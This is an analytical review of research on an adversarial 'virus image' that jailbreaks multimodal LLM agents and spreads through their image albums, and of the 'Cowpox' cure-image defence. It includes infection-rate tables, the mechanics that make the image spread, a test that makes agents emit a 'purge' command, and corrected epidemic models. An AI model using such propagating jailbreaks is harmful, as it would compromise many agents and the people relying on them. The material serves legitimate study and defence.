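With perfect retrieval and an album of at least two images, the only solutions are c = 0 and c = 1. So once the image takes hold, it should reach every agent and stay there. The table compares this equation, which is also not in the published analysis, with the constant-γ version.

| Album length | β | Plateau with constant γ | Plateau allowing for repeat copies |
|---|---|---|---|
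| 10 | 1.0 | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 33% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 38% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 17% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold is the same in both columns, but just above it, many more agents remain carriers than the original equation predicts. With albums of ten, a defence that lowered β from 1 to 0.2 would halve the number of carriers if γ were constant, but when repeat copies are counted, 84% of agents remain carriers.

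Even the figures in the second column are probably too low. They are calculated with the same β however many copies an album contains, but each extra copy replaces an ordinary picture that might have matched the plan better.

In the extreme case, no ordinary pictures are left, because agents in the simulation receive pictures only from one another. With perfect retrieval, once every agent is a carrier, each answering turn adds another copy of the virus image and pushes out an older picture. After about 20 more rounds, a typical album of ten contains only copies of the virus image. If this happens to every album, an agent will send the virus image whatever it plans to show, and no change to the retrieval module can help. The guarantee that the infection dies out from any starting level when β ≤ 2γ then no longer applies, because β stays at 1 and γ at 0. A defence that starts this late has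 to delete images or bring in new ones from outside.

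## What did the simulations show?

The virus image spread almost as well as an ideal one when the agents' conversations were simple, and somewhat less well when they were more varied. Gu and colleagues planted one copy among 256 agents. About 78–91% of the agents produced the harmful text in round 16, and 98–99% in round 24. The experiments date from early 2024 and used small open models.

### How they measured infection

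For each run, Gu and colleagues picked a harmful sentence at random and made an image for it. They put the image in the album of one agent in a new population and let the agents chat, usually for 32 rounds. Most of the published figures are averages over five sentences.

The current infection ratio is the share of agents that produce the exact sentence in a given round, and the cumulative ratio is the share that have produced it at least once so far. The cumulative ratio can't fall even if every agent recovers, so the current ratio is a better guide to how many agents the attacker controls. The figures below are current ratios unless labelled cumulative.

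Making one image took 12,800 small adjustments, or 100 passes through the 512 sample chats in batches of four. More passes did not always produce a better image. In one preliminary comparison, the version after 50 passes had infected 85% of agents cumulatively by round 16, compared with 66% for the version after 100 passes. Gu and colleagues therefore tested a version every ten passes and kept the best, which reached 88%. Their method also carries part of the direction of earlier adjustments into each new one. Without this, the best version reached 59%.

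### One image among 256 agents

The main comparison used both the short instructions and the role-play instructions, which make the chats more varied. The table shows the percentage of agents producing the harmful sentence and the average round in which that percentage first reached 90%.

| Alteration to the image | Instructions | Round 8 | Round 16 | Round 24 | First round at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
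| Border, 6 pixels wide | Short | 14.1 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 16.0 |
| Border, 6 pixels wide | Role-play | 9.5 | 81.5 | 98.0 | 19.0 |
| Border, 8 pixels wide | Short | 14.1 | 90.6 | 99.2 | 16.0 |
| Border, 8 pixels wide | Role-play | 12.0 | 86.6 | 98.4 | 17.4 |
| All pixels, up to 8 steps of 255 | Short | 14.1 | 90.4 | 98.7 | 16.2 |
| All pixels, up to 8 steps of 255 | Role-play | 10.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 18.0 |
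| All pixels, up to 16 steps of 255 | Short | 14.1 | 90.6 | 99.2 | 16.0 |
| All pixels, up to 16 steps of 255 | Role-play | 10.5 | 82.4 | 98.8 | 17.6 |

Role-play delayed the 90% mark by one to three rounds. It did not stop the spread, and by round 24 the difference had almost disappeared.

The four rows for short instructions all start at 14.1% and have the same cumulative figures throughout: 59 of the 256 agents by round 8, 240 by round 16 and 255 by round 24. Each row averages five runs with different sentences and different images. Twenty runs are unlikely to match this exactly unless the same agents met in the same order every time, so the simulation probably reused one sequence of random pairings. The role-play results fit this explanation, because none of them exceeds a cumulative 240 agents by round 16.

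If so, the averages show how much the result depends on the harmful sentence, but not how much it depends on which agents happen to be paired. The pairings can matter when the spread starts from a single copy. For an ideal image, the round-by-round rule predicts 9.4% at round 8 and 83.2% at round 16, so these runs were about one round ahead of the expected course. A lead of that size is ordinary luck, and another sequence of pairings could easily have put every row in the table a round or two later.

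With the reused pairings, an image that never fails would reach 90.6% at round 16, the maximum possible, so the shortfall from that figure in the role-play rows must come from the image.

Small differences between rows are harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues report the standard role-play settings twice, here and as the baseline for their tests of memory length, and the two sets of results for round 16 differ by 2 to 7 percentage points. The 16-step pixel attack, for example, scores 82.4% in one and 89.7% in the other. Gu and colleagues conclude that larger alterations work better. In the table, the border attack with the larger alteration did do better (86.6% against 81.5%), but some repeats of the same settings differed by as much. Better evidence for their conclusion is that the attack sometimes failed outright with even smaller alterations.

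A second group has since obtained a similar result. Ma and colleagues report cumulative infection of over 95% in populations without their defence.

### Attacks that don't spread

Gu and colleagues compared the virus image with three simpler attacks on 256 agents. One used a picture bearing the words "Select me", and another used written instructions planted in an agent's chat history. Neither infected any agents.

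The retrieval module had to select the picture and the model had to follow its instruction, but the picture's wording could help only with the second step. A multimodal model may follow an instruction that it reads in a picture, as people had found with OpenAI's GPT-4V. The retrieval module doesn't follow instructions, and a picture of text about being selected is not an especially good match for a plan about a cushion. The planted message's weakness was that it would drop out of the history after three rounds unless the agent repeated it.

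These failures are weak evidence about written attacks in general, because Gu and colleagues describe one template for each, while the virus image went through thousands of adjustments. Ma and colleagues cite later work on the Troublemaker attack, in which malicious text did spread between agents.

The third alternative was to jailbreak one agent per round with an ordinary adversarial image or prompt. This reaches 32 of the 256 agents, or an eighth of the population, in 32 rounds, though that figure is more a calculation than a finding. The virus image infected all 256 agents in the same time.

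### The million-agent run

In the title of *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues claim that one image can jailbreak a million agents. They write in the abstract that it is enough to feed the image to "any randomly chosen agent". They describe the million-agent simulation in the same terms in the caption to their opening figure, where they report infection close to 100% after 27 to 31 rounds, and they repeat this description on Sea AI Lab's web page.

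However, Gu and colleagues describe starting from 1,024 copies of the adversarial image in their experimental section and an appendix, and they give the starting share of carriers as 1/1,024 in their conference slides.

The reported results fit only if the simulation started with 1,024 copies of the adversarial image. The table below applies the round-by-round rule to 1,048,576 agents, the exact size of the population described as a "million", and assumes that every transmission succeeds and no agent recovers. This calculation does not appear in *Agent Smith*.

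| Round | Predicted from 1,024 copies | Predicted from one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 96.25% | 0.7% |
| 31 | over 99.9% | 23% |
| 39 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The measured infection rate in round 22 was 96.23%. An outbreak starting from a single copy would have needed about 17 more rounds to reach that rate, the usual delay when the starting number of copies is a thousand times smaller. Chance can speed up a single-copy outbreak by a round or two, but not by 17.

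Gu and colleagues also ran two smaller populations with the same starting share, and all three results at round 22 are close together.

| Agents | Copies at the start | Measured at round 22 | Gap from the predicted 96.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 16 | 95.03% | 1.22 points |
| 131,072 | 128 | 96.02% | 0.23 points |
| 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 96.23% | 0.02 points |

The gap shrinks as the number of copies grows, as it would from chance alone. Chance can slightly shift the combined result of 16 outbreaks that begin separately, but its effects average out almost completely over 1,024. By a rough estimate, also not in the paper, chance should typically move the three results by about 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 points.

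This agreement supports the view that the image was nearly ideal. It does not test the claim that the time to infect everyone grows with the logarithm of the population, because with the starting share fixed, the three populations follow nearly the same curve regardless of size. The only direct evidence for that claim comes from the single-copy runs with 256 and 1,024 agents, where the larger population took longer, as expected. For an ideal image, the logarithmic rule predicts a difference of about three and a half rounds.

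The headline claim is very probably still true, although no one has shown it in a single run. Gu and colleagues skipped the growth from one carrier to 1,024. In a population of a million, this should be the easiest part of the outbreak, because almost every agent that a carrier meets is clean. The main danger to the attacker is that the first copy disappears before it spreads. With perfect retrieval and a full album of ten images, that would happen only if the agent holding it answered ten times before asking a single question, and the chance of that is one in 1,024.

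Starting from one copy instead of 1,024 would have taken about 50% longer to reach the same stage. Even with 1,024 copies, simulating 32 rounds with a million agents took nearly a month on eight A100 graphics processors, a type that companies use to run large models. The model had to write a plan, a question and an answer for every chat, or about 50 million pieces of text in total.

The computation required also explains why Gu and colleagues report only one harmful sentence for each of the three large populations. They appear to have used the short instructions as well, since they describe these runs before they introduce the role-play version. The largest experiments therefore probably used the easier of the two conditions. Role-play slowed the image by a few rounds in the smaller population, and there is no obvious reason why it would have a larger effect among a million agents, but nobody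 has published that run.

### Longer histories and shorter albums

The remaining experiments returned to small populations, mostly of 256 agents with role-play instructions. Gu and colleagues first changed how much the agents remember.

The researchers made the adversarial images using histories of three exchanges. The images might have failed with longer histories, since the model would read more text that varies from agent to agent. When the researchers lengthened the history to as many as 15 exchanges, infection at round 16 rose from 78% to 87% for the narrower border, fell from 85% to 78% for the fainter pixel attack and hardly changed for the wider border. These changes have no consistent direction and are not much larger than the differences between repeated runs.

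A longer history also keeps harmful text in the model's context for longer. If the feedback loop that Wu and colleagues describe were important here, infection might be expected to speed up in all four versions of the attack, but it did not. This is only weak evidence against the loop, because agents were already retrieving the image nearly every time, so the retrieval rate had little room to rise.

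Album length had a clearer effect. The table gives the results for two of the attacks.

| Pictures in the album | Wider border: infected at round 16 | Wider border: first round at 90% | Fainter pixel attack: infected at round 16 | Fainter pixel attack: first round at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 23.2 | 44% | 23.8 |
| 4 | 78% | 18.6 | 72% | 19.0 |
| 6 | 90% | 16.2 | 86% | 18.0 |
| 8 | 89% | 17.0 | 86% | 17.6 |
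| 10 | 89% | 16.8 | 85% | 18.0 |

Cutting the album from ten pictures to two delayed the 90% mark by about six rounds, because more of the early carriers lost the image before they could pass it on. Increasing the album beyond six pictures made almost no difference.

At round 16 the shortest album had cut infection by a third or more, but a few rounds later more than 90% of agents were producing the harmful sentence.

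### Fewer sample chats and damaged pictures

To test how much the attack depends on having 512 sample chats, Gu and colleagues made images from smaller samples, repeatedly halving the number of chats down to one. For both border and pixel attacks, infection at round 16 generally rose with the number of chats, but some small samples were enough to infect a substantial share of the population. The experiment did not test chats from a different kind of system than the one under attack.

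In another test, Gu and colleagues randomly altered pictures during the simulation, resizing them to between 224 and 448 pixels, mirroring them half the time and applying JPEG compression half the time. Infection still climbed to around 90%, but then fluctuated from round to round instead of settling near 100%, probably because the image is randomly distorted each time it is shown, and some distortions stop it from working in that chat.

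The attacker had two advantages in this test. Gu and colleagues altered the image more than in the main experiments, using either a border 16 pixels wide, which covers about 18% of the picture, or changes of up to 32 steps in every colour value. Either would be easier to notice. The attacker also knew which distortions to expect, because Gu and colleagues had applied the same three kinds while making the image. The result therefore shows that an attacker can prepare for ordinary processing. An unexpected distortion or a deliberate attempt to clean the pictures might weaken the attack more. Gu and colleagues leave such defences to future work and expect attackers to adapt to them.

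### Other models and harmful commands

The attack also worked on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and on the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, another open multimodal model. In a mixed population, half the agents ran on InstructBLIP and half on the smaller LLaVA. By the end, almost all agents of both kinds had produced the harmful sentence.

The mixed population shows that one image can work on two models. The variety was limited, however, because both models are built around versions of the same language model, Vicuna, and the two halves of the population differed only in their multimodal model. Gu and colleagues report no test on a model that the image was not made for, so their results don't show whether a virus image could infect agents whose weights the attacker has never had.

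In another experiment, Gu and colleagues made the target a command instead of an offensive sentence. The command calls a function named "purge" with the value "humans". Almost all the agents wrote it before round 24.

The function was a placeholder that only printed a message saying the purge had started. The experiment shows that an infected agent can write a well-formed command, and without further checks, the software that receives the command would run it like a legitimate one. The experiment does not show what would happen in a system that limits which functions an agent may call or asks a person to confirm the calls, and how much harm the command does depends on those safeguards.

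### Runs in which the image spread but the text did not

The attack sometimes failed when Gu and colleagues combined role-play with very small alterations (borders narrower than 6 pixels or pixel changes of less than 8 steps). They publish three examples, all with a 4-pixel border, which covers just under 5% of the picture. They don't report how many runs failed in total, so the failure rate at these sizes is unknown.

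Gu and colleagues measured β (the retrieval rate) and α in every round to find out why infection grew slowly, dropped suddenly or stayed low in these runs. They calculated α separately for questioners and answerers, multiplying β by how often the model then produced the exact sentence.

β stayed high in all three runs while both versions of α fell, so the fall must have come from the model's response.

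It makes sense that the model's response would fail first. To be retrieved, the image only has to beat at most nine other pictures, and a narrow win is as good as a wide one. To produce the sentence, it has to make the model choose the right word every time, perhaps 15 or 20 times in a row, whatever is in the agent's history. If each word had a 99% chance of being right, a sentence of 20 words would come out exactly right only about 82% of the time. At 95% per word, the figure drops to 36%. (The percentages are invented, but they show how a small loss of control can have a large effect on α.)

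If the conversations drifted away from the sample chats, as Gu and colleagues suggest, the outbreak itself may have contributed to the drift. All the sample chats came from a healthy population, but once the image has spread, the agents' histories fill up with the harmful sentence and imperfect copies of it. The successful runs show that a strong image still works under these conditions, but a weak one may not.

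These runs also show that α can't always be treated as a constant, because a fixed probability can't produce a sudden drop in the middle of a run in a population of this size.

### Does exact matching undercount the harm?

In the failed runs it clearly does, because many outputs nearly matched the chosen sentence. One differed only by the word "as" and the agent's own name at the end.

Gu and colleagues therefore scored the outputs from round 31 with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that compares the words and short phrases in two texts. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts. The three runs averaged 0.83, 0.58 and 0.63. When they counted every output that scored above 0.5 as harmful, the infection curves rose, and they concluded that their main experiments underestimate the attack.

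That conclusion is right in direction, but the size of the effect depends on where Gu and colleagues set the threshold. Two of the three averages are only a little above 0.5, so a slightly stricter threshold could remove many of the extra cases. Another limitation is that BLEU measures similarity of wording, not harm. An output could share most of its words with the chosen sentence but turn it into a refusal, or share few of them and be just as abusive. The separately collected toxicity scores are therefore a useful check, and they were also well above zero in all three runs.

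In the successful runs, 98–99% of agents matched the sentence exactly by round 24, so requiring an exact match could have missed very few infected agents by then. A looser rule might show infection arriving a little earlier.

Exact matching is a better test for commands than for insults, because a command with a missing bracket or a stray sentence after it may not run, while an insult with one word changed is still an insult. If the target in the failed runs had been the "purge" command, many of the near misses would probably have done nothing.

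## Under what condition does a cure image provably restore the population?

Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that meets their condition, β ≤ 2γ. Wu and colleagues proposed the first practical defence, Cowpox. Its name recalls the mild infection that Edward Jenner used in 1796 to protect people against smallpox.

In Cowpox, a few agents under the defender's control make the cure image and release it. Wu and colleagues prove that the cure takes over if ε, the chance that it converts an infected agent, is greater than η, the chance that the virus converts a cured one. The proof assumes that agents never lose the cure. If they can lose it, the cure may need a larger advantage, and with a small one both images can keep circulating.

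### What the defender's agents do

Wu and colleagues assume that the defender has full access to only a few agents, four of 128 in most of their tests. The others may run on other people's phones or vehicles, and adding a defence to every agent would be expensive.

The defender's agents chat like the rest, so the virus image can infect them too. But a language model checks whether each of their answers is harmful. The model receives the answer inside a template chosen at random from a varied pool, which makes it harder for an attacker to design an output that evades the check. If the model flags an answer, the defender's agent makes a cure image and replaces the virus image in its album with it. The agent can then pass the cure on whenever it asks a question.

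Wu and colleagues argue that the inspector doesn't have to be very accurate. If it misses a harmful answer, the agent will probably meet the virus image again, which gives the inspector another chance. False alarms are rare across the population because so few agents run the check. But the repeated checks are less independent than this suggests. Infected agents write the same sentence every time and only the template changes, so an inspector that misjudges the sentence once may well do so again.

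The inspection also depends on infected agents writing something harmful. If an image spread without causing this, nothing would prompt the defender's agents to make a cure.

### Two ways to make the cure

Wu and colleagues adjust the cure image so that it matches more closely than the virus image the plans that infected agents write after harmful chats.

One method starts from the virus image itself. The full version changes the pixels to improve the match with those plans and to make the model less likely to write the harmful text. Wu and colleagues found that improving the match was usually enough, because the harmful effect disappeared along the way. They compare this to a neural network that loses an old skill while learning a new one. The harmful effect may simply depend on a precise pattern of pixel values, which further changes destroy unless the calculation preserves it.

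This method can recover what the picture originally showed. In one example, agents that saw the virus image called for a mass shooting. Agents that saw the cure described a group of people walking down a dirt road, as an agent had when shown the unaltered picture. The method suits systems whose agents collect their own pictures, since the attacked picture may contain useful information.

The other method starts from a harmless picture that the defender's agent has saved from earlier chats. The model writes a caption for it, and the defender adjusts the pixels to match both the caption and the infected agents' plans, stopping once the picture scores at least as high as the virus image on those plans. Matching the caption keeps the picture easy to retrieve for ordinary uses. This method suits attacks whose virus image shows nothing worth recovering.

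### How one agent recovers

Wu and colleagues follow an agent called Mary through infection and recovery. Early in the run, the first infected agent sends Mary the virus image, and both write the harmful sentence. Mary is still writing it more than 20 rounds later.

Then an agent called Leanna shows Mary a cure image and asks about the fish in a fishbowl. Mary answers normally and stores the image. In the next round Mary asks the question, and the retrieval module returns the cure image because it scores slightly higher than the virus image. Mary asks Trevor, a snooty bird, about the fishbowl, and Trevor replies that it isn't particularly interested.

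Mary now spreads the cure, but its album still contains three copies of the virus image. "Cured" therefore describes which image an agent retrieves, and a cured agent can still carry the virus image. The cure is the newest picture in Mary's album, so all three virus copies will drop out before it does. If an agent receives a copy of the virus image after the cure, the cure drops out before that copy does.

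### Why a few defenders can be enough

The cure spreads through the same chats as the virus, so the defender doesn't have to reach every agent. For a similar reason, biologists have proposed vaccines that pass from one host to another. These would lower the share of a population that needs direct vaccination, according to *Suppressing evolution in genetically engineered systems through repeated supplementation*.

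However, the defence cannot start until one of the defender's agents receives the virus image, so a handful of defenders might end an outbreak in a very large population but could not prevent one. If the virus reaches agents in random order and the inspector recognises it at once, then with k defenders it infects on average about 1/(k + 1) of the population before it reaches any of them (a simple calculation that is not in *Cowpox*). With four defenders this is a fifth, or about 26 agents out of 128 and 200,000 out of a million.

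### Two images in one population

Wu and colleagues model the period after the first cure appears. Each agent is clean, infected or cured, and four kinds of chat can change the answerer's state. The model adds three probabilities to β. δ is the chance that a cured questioner passes the cure to a clean answerer, ε is the chance that it cures an infected answerer, and η is the chance that an infected questioner infects a cured answerer.

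Suppose that 500 of 1,000 agents are infected, 100 are cured and 400 are clean. They form 500 chats, and these are the ones that matter:

| Questioner | Answerer | Expected chats | Chance of a change | Answerers that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | Clean | 100 | β = 0.9 | 90 become infected |
| Cured | Clean | 20 | δ = 0.6 | 12 become cured |
| Cured | Infected | 25 | ε = 0.6 | 15 become cured |
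| Infected | Cured | 25 | η = 0.2 | 5 become infected |

After this round, 580 agents are infected, 122 are cured and 298 are clean. The infection is still growing, but mostly by spreading to clean agents. In the chats between infected and cured agents, the cure gains 15 agents and loses 5.

The last two kinds of chat are equally common in this example. This holds on average however many infected and cured agents there are, because random pairing makes an infected agent as likely to question a cured one as the other way round. Being more common therefore gives the virus no advantage in these chats, and the outcome depends only on whether ε or η is larger.

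Let x, y and z be the shares of clean, infected and cured agents, so that x + y + z = 1. The expected changes in one round are

change in y = ½ × [βxy − (ε − η)yz]

change in z = ½ × [δxz + (ε − η)yz].

ε and η appear only as the difference ε − η. While this is positive, the infected share starts to fall once (ε − η)z exceeds βx, which means that the cure is converting infected agents faster than the virus is finding clean ones.

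Epidemiologists call models of this form superinfection models. As *The adaptive evolution of virulence* explains, each host in a superinfection model has one strain at a time and strains can displace one another, while a coinfection model lets a host have several at once. Mary's album held both images, so a coinfection model would be closer to the real mechanism. Wu and colleagues' simpler model treats the competition between the images in an album as if it ended immediately.

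### The proof

Wu and colleagues simplify the model by setting δ equal to ε and leaving out recovery (γ = 0). The change in the cured share becomes

½ × [εxz + εyz − ηyz] = ½ × z × [ε(1 − z) − ηy],

because x + y = 1 − z.

The infected and cured shares cannot add up to more than 1, so y is at most 1 − z. Replacing y with 1 − z makes the subtracted term as large as possible, and the change in z is therefore at least

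½ × (ε − η) × z × (1 − z).

If ε is greater than η, this is positive whenever some agents are cured and others are not. The cured share keeps rising and cannot level off below 1, because at any lower level it would still be growing at a definite rate. As it approaches 1, the infected share falls to 0.

The shares must converge because the cured share only rises and can't exceed 1. In their proof, Wu and colleagues justify convergence only by saying that the shares always lie between 0 and 1, which isn't enough because a quantity can stay in that range and oscillate forever.

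The lower bound also gives an estimate of how many chat rounds are "enough", which Wu and colleagues do not calculate. It follows the same S-shaped curve as the early spread of the virus, with a growth rate of (ε − η)/2. In the worst case, four agents out of 128 are cured and all the others are infected. The cured share then reaches 99% after about 40 rounds if ε − η is 0.4, and after about 160 if it is 0.1. Starting with four cured agents in a million takes about 85 rounds at a difference of 0.4, only about twice as long as with 128 agents.

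Assuming that δ equals ε simplifies the algebra, but the result holds without it. Without forgetting, clean agents can become infected or cured but never become clean again. As long as β and δ are both positive, the clean share shrinks towards zero, and the long-run outcome depends only on the interaction between infected and cured agents. Cured agents eventually replace infected ones if ε is greater than η, and infected agents replace cured ones if ε is smaller.

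Ma and colleagues restate the model and also require ε to be greater than β. The proof doesn't use this requirement. With β = 0.9, δ = ε = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the virus infects clean agents more easily than the cure converts any agent, but the cure still takes over. A higher β raises the peak of the outbreak but doesn't change how it ends.

### Why a tie is not enough

Wu and colleagues first state their condition as ε ≥ η, but the correct condition is the strict inequality ε > η, which they use when they give the result.

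If ε equals η, the cure and the virus gain equally from each other, and both grow only by reaching clean agents. When no clean agents are left, the shares stop changing. For example, suppose all four probabilities are 0.5, and 40% of agents start out infected, 10% cured and 50% clean. The infected and cured shares grow by the same factor each round, so their ratio stays four to one and the population ends up 80% infected and 20% cured.

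Wu and colleagues also treat ε > η as equivalent to the cure having a higher average retrieval score than the virus image. A higher average makes the condition more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because retrieval depends on which image scores higher each time, not on by how much. Suppose three plans are equally common. The cure scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and the virus image scores 0.6 on all three. The cure has the higher average, about 0.63, but scores lower on two of the three plans. If every questioner passed its image on, ε would be about 0.33 and η about 0.67. The defender should therefore check how often the cure outscores the virus image across many plans.

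### Do agents keep the cure?

Wu and colleagues justify their simplification by assuming an infinitely long chat history. An agent that has seen the harmful text then always retains it, so its plans always favour the cure. In the standard simulations, the history holds only three exchanges.

Even an infinite history would not make γ zero, because albums would still discard old pictures. Wu and colleagues observed that agents with smaller albums tended to lose the cure and become vulnerable again. *Controlling epidemics with transmissible vaccines* makes a similar simplification in its models by assuming that a vaccine gives perfect protection for life.

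A short history also affects δ. Wu and colleagues note that the retrieval module favours the cure only when the agent's history contains harmful text. An infected agent already has such text, so it can start spreading the cure immediately. A clean agent has only ordinary chats in its history, so it may keep the cure in its album but seldom show it to other agents. If δ counts only the clean agents that go on to spread the cure, it could be well below ε.

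The difference should grow as the outbreak ends. Agents stop encountering the harmful text, their histories clear within three rounds, and the cure loses much of its advantage over ordinary images.

This also affects the objection by Ma and colleagues that a cured population keeps returning to the same picture. They show mathematically that as the cured share approaches 1, the variety of pictures that agents retrieve falls to the variety among cured agents, which they take to be close to zero. The objection is fair if agents favour the cure permanently, as the proof assumes. If agents favour it only after harmful chats, they should return to ordinary pictures once the outbreak ends, but would also gradually lose their protection.

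### Adding forgetting to the model

The following extension is not in *Cowpox*. It gives infected and cured agents the same chance γ of becoming clean in each round, because both images leave the album through the same queue:

change in y = ½ × [βxy − (ε − η)yz] − γy

change in z = ½ × [δxz + (ε − η)yz] − γz.

If the virus has disappeared from the population, the cure can spread only to clean agents, while some cured agents lose it. When δ is greater than 2γ, the cured share settles at 1 − 2γ/δ and the clean share at 2γ/δ. Otherwise, the cure dies out.

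Now suppose a few agents become infected again. Epidemiologists use the same test for competing strains, asking whether one can enter a population where another has settled, as in *A two-strain model of infectious disease spread with asymmetric temporary immunity periods* (2023). From the equation for y, the new infections decline if

βx < 2γ + (ε − η)z.

The left-hand side reflects how fast the virus finds clean agents. The right-hand side combines the two ways in which infected agents stop being infected, by forgetting the virus and by converting to the cure. Putting in x = 2γ/δ and z = 1 − 2γ/δ gives the condition

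ε − η > 2γ(β − δ) / (δ − 2γ), with δ > 2γ.

With no forgetting, the right-hand side is zero and the condition becomes ε > η, as in the original proof. With forgetting, there are always some clean agents. If the virus spreads to them more easily than the cure does (β > δ), the cure has to make up for this by prevailing more often when the two compete directly.

For example, let γ = 0.05, β = 0.9 and δ = 0.3. Without the virus, two-thirds of agents are cured and one-third are clean. The required difference is

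0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.3.

The table shows where the population settles for different values of ε − η. By the original proof, which leaves out forgetting, the cure would take over completely in every row.

| ε − η | Clean | Infected | Cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 0% | 67% |

At 0.05 the cure is slightly better in direct contests but dies out, because agents forget it faster than it spreads. Between 0.075 and 0.3 both images persist.

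### How far to trust the extension

The condition establishes local stability, meaning that a few new infections cannot restart an outbreak in a population that has already settled on the cure. It doesn't prove that a heavily infected population will reach that state.

In *Global stability of a multistrain SIS model with superinfection and patch structure*, Dénes, Muroya and Röst (2018) proved a result for the special case where the stronger strain takes over infected hosts at the same rate as it infects clean ones (here, ε − η = δ). In that case, the population approaches the same final state from any starting mixture that contains all the strains. Depending on the rates, that state can contain one strain or several, so mixed outcomes like those in the table are already known in such models.

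The extension also ignores that the defender's agents are a permanent source of the cure. They can make a new cure whenever they recognise the virus image, so the cure can return even if every other agent forgets it. Recovery is therefore easier than the condition suggests, although four agents in a large population would still respond late to a new outbreak.

The constant γ also makes the condition too strict, because it leaves out repeat copies of the cure. With albums of ten and δ = 0.3, the earlier equation for repeat copies gives a cured share of about 97% instead of 67%. That leaves so few clean agents that the virus could not return even if ε and η were equal.

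This result depends heavily on δ. If δ is 0.15, the same calculation gives a cured share of only 63%, and the cure needs an advantage of about 0.37. An average picture in an album of ten has a transmission probability of 0.1, so a δ of 0.15 would mean that clean agents retrieve the cure only slightly more often than an average picture. How often clean agents retrieve a cure may therefore matter more to whether it lasts than how well it competes with the virus.

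### Starving the virus or outcompeting it

The condition β ≤ 2γ is the re-entry test for the case with no cure (x = 1 and z = 0). A defence that meets this condition makes the virus die out without a competing image. In the example, the defence would have to cut β from 0.9 to 0.1 or raise γ from 0.05 to 0.45.

A cure can leave both values unchanged. It outcompetes the virus by occupying agents the virus would otherwise infect and converting those already infected. The protection lasts only while enough agents hold the cure.

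The two approaches can also conflict. Shortening the album raises γ, which helps to eliminate the virus but also makes agents lose the cure image sooner. With albums of two or three pictures, a cure with δ = 0.3 cannot persist once the virus is gone, while a virus image with β = 0.9 can still spread.

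## How well did the cure work when tested?

In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the cure ended or nearly ended every outbreak, but only after most of the agents had produced the harmful text. In each simulation, 128 LLaVA-1.5 agents chatted for 64 rounds. Each agent had role-play instructions, an album of ten pictures and a history of three exchanges. The defender controlled four of the agents, about 3%.

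The table gives percentages of agents. In cells with two figures, the left is for cures made from the virus image and the right is for cures made from a harmless picture.

| Alteration to the virus image | Peak, no defence | Peak, Cowpox | Round 50, no defence | Round 50, Cowpox | Ever infected by round 32, Cowpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, 6 pixels wide | 99 | 74 / 73 | 94 | 3 / 3 | 91 / 90 |
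| Border, 8 pixels wide | 99 | 76 / 78 | 99 | 2 / 0 | 91 / 92 |
| All pixels, up to 8 steps of 255 | 99 | 55 / 55 | 97 | 3 / 1 | 84 / 84 |
| All pixels, up to 16 steps of 255 | 100 | 69 / 71 | 94 | 2 / 3 | 90 / 91 |

Wu and colleagues consider cures made from the virus image stronger, because that image already has a high retrieval score. Peak infection differed little between the two kinds of cure, but under all four attacks, infection fell back to 10% one or two rounds sooner with cures made from the virus image.

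### Recovery more than prevention

In most of the defended runs, about nine in ten agents had written the harmful sentence at least once by round 32. The share stayed below 95% in all eight runs, so at least seven of the 128 agents never wrote it in each run. Wu and colleagues credit the defence with sparing nearly 10% of the population.

The value of this recovery depends on what infected agents do. If they write insults, stopping after 40 rounds is far better than never stopping. If they issue a command, like the "purge" call that Gu and colleagues tested, most will have issued it before the cure arrives.

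The peak is high because the cure starts late and from a single agent. By the estimate given earlier, the virus infects about a fifth of the population before it reaches the first of the four defenders. At that point, about 26 agents are spreading the virus and one is spreading the cure.

### How strong was the cure?

Wu and colleagues don't report how readily the cure and the virus convert each other's agents (ε and η), but the speed of the recovery gives a rough idea of the difference between the two.

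With the 6-pixel border and a cure made from the virus image, infection fell from 55% in round 32 to 10% or less by round 38. Assuming all the other agents were already cured in round 32, infection in the model would fall below 10% in round 37 if the cure won every contest from then on (ε = 1 and η = 0). If ε − η were only 0.4, 27% of agents would still be infected in round 38. The cure therefore seems to have won nearly every contest at this stage.

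The model fits the end of the outbreak less well. With ε − η close to 1, infection should roughly halve in each round once it is rare, and none should remain by round 50. But in seven of the eight defended runs, one to four agents were still producing the harmful text in that round. This would happen if the cure lost its advantage as harmful text dropped out of the agents' histories, although old copies of the virus image in cured agents' albums could also cause it. Wu and colleagues write that the cure *nearly* eradicates the virus, which describes these runs more accurately than the full recovery in their proof.

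### Impossible entries in the results

Some of the published figures cannot be right. In three of the twelve runs, the current figure exceeds the cumulative one, which is impossible because any agent that produces the harmful text in round 16 has also produced it at least once by then.

| Run | Infected in round 16 | Ever infected by round 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel border, no defence | 60.94% (78 agents) | 43.75% (56 agents) |
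| All pixels, up to 16 steps, no defence | 60.94% (78 agents) | 43.75% (56 agents) |
| All pixels, up to 16 steps, cure made from the virus image | 32.03% (41 agents) | 30.47% (39 agents) |

The two undefended runs in this table also match in every other published figure except the peak. Two different attacks are unlikely to produce so many identical numbers, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

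A smaller inconsistency suggests that some columns count rounds differently. In one run with the 8-pixel border, 85.94% of agents had been infected by round 24, but the table lists round 25 as the first in which the share reached 85%. A one-round shift could also explain the excess of two agents in the defended run above, but not an excess of 22, which would take a shift of two or three rounds.

Each row very probably describes a single run. All but one of the 84 infection percentages correspond to a whole number of agents out of 128, which would rarely happen if they were averages over several runs. The exception, 98.84%, would be 126.5 agents and is probably a misprint. Wu and colleagues report no repeats or error ranges.

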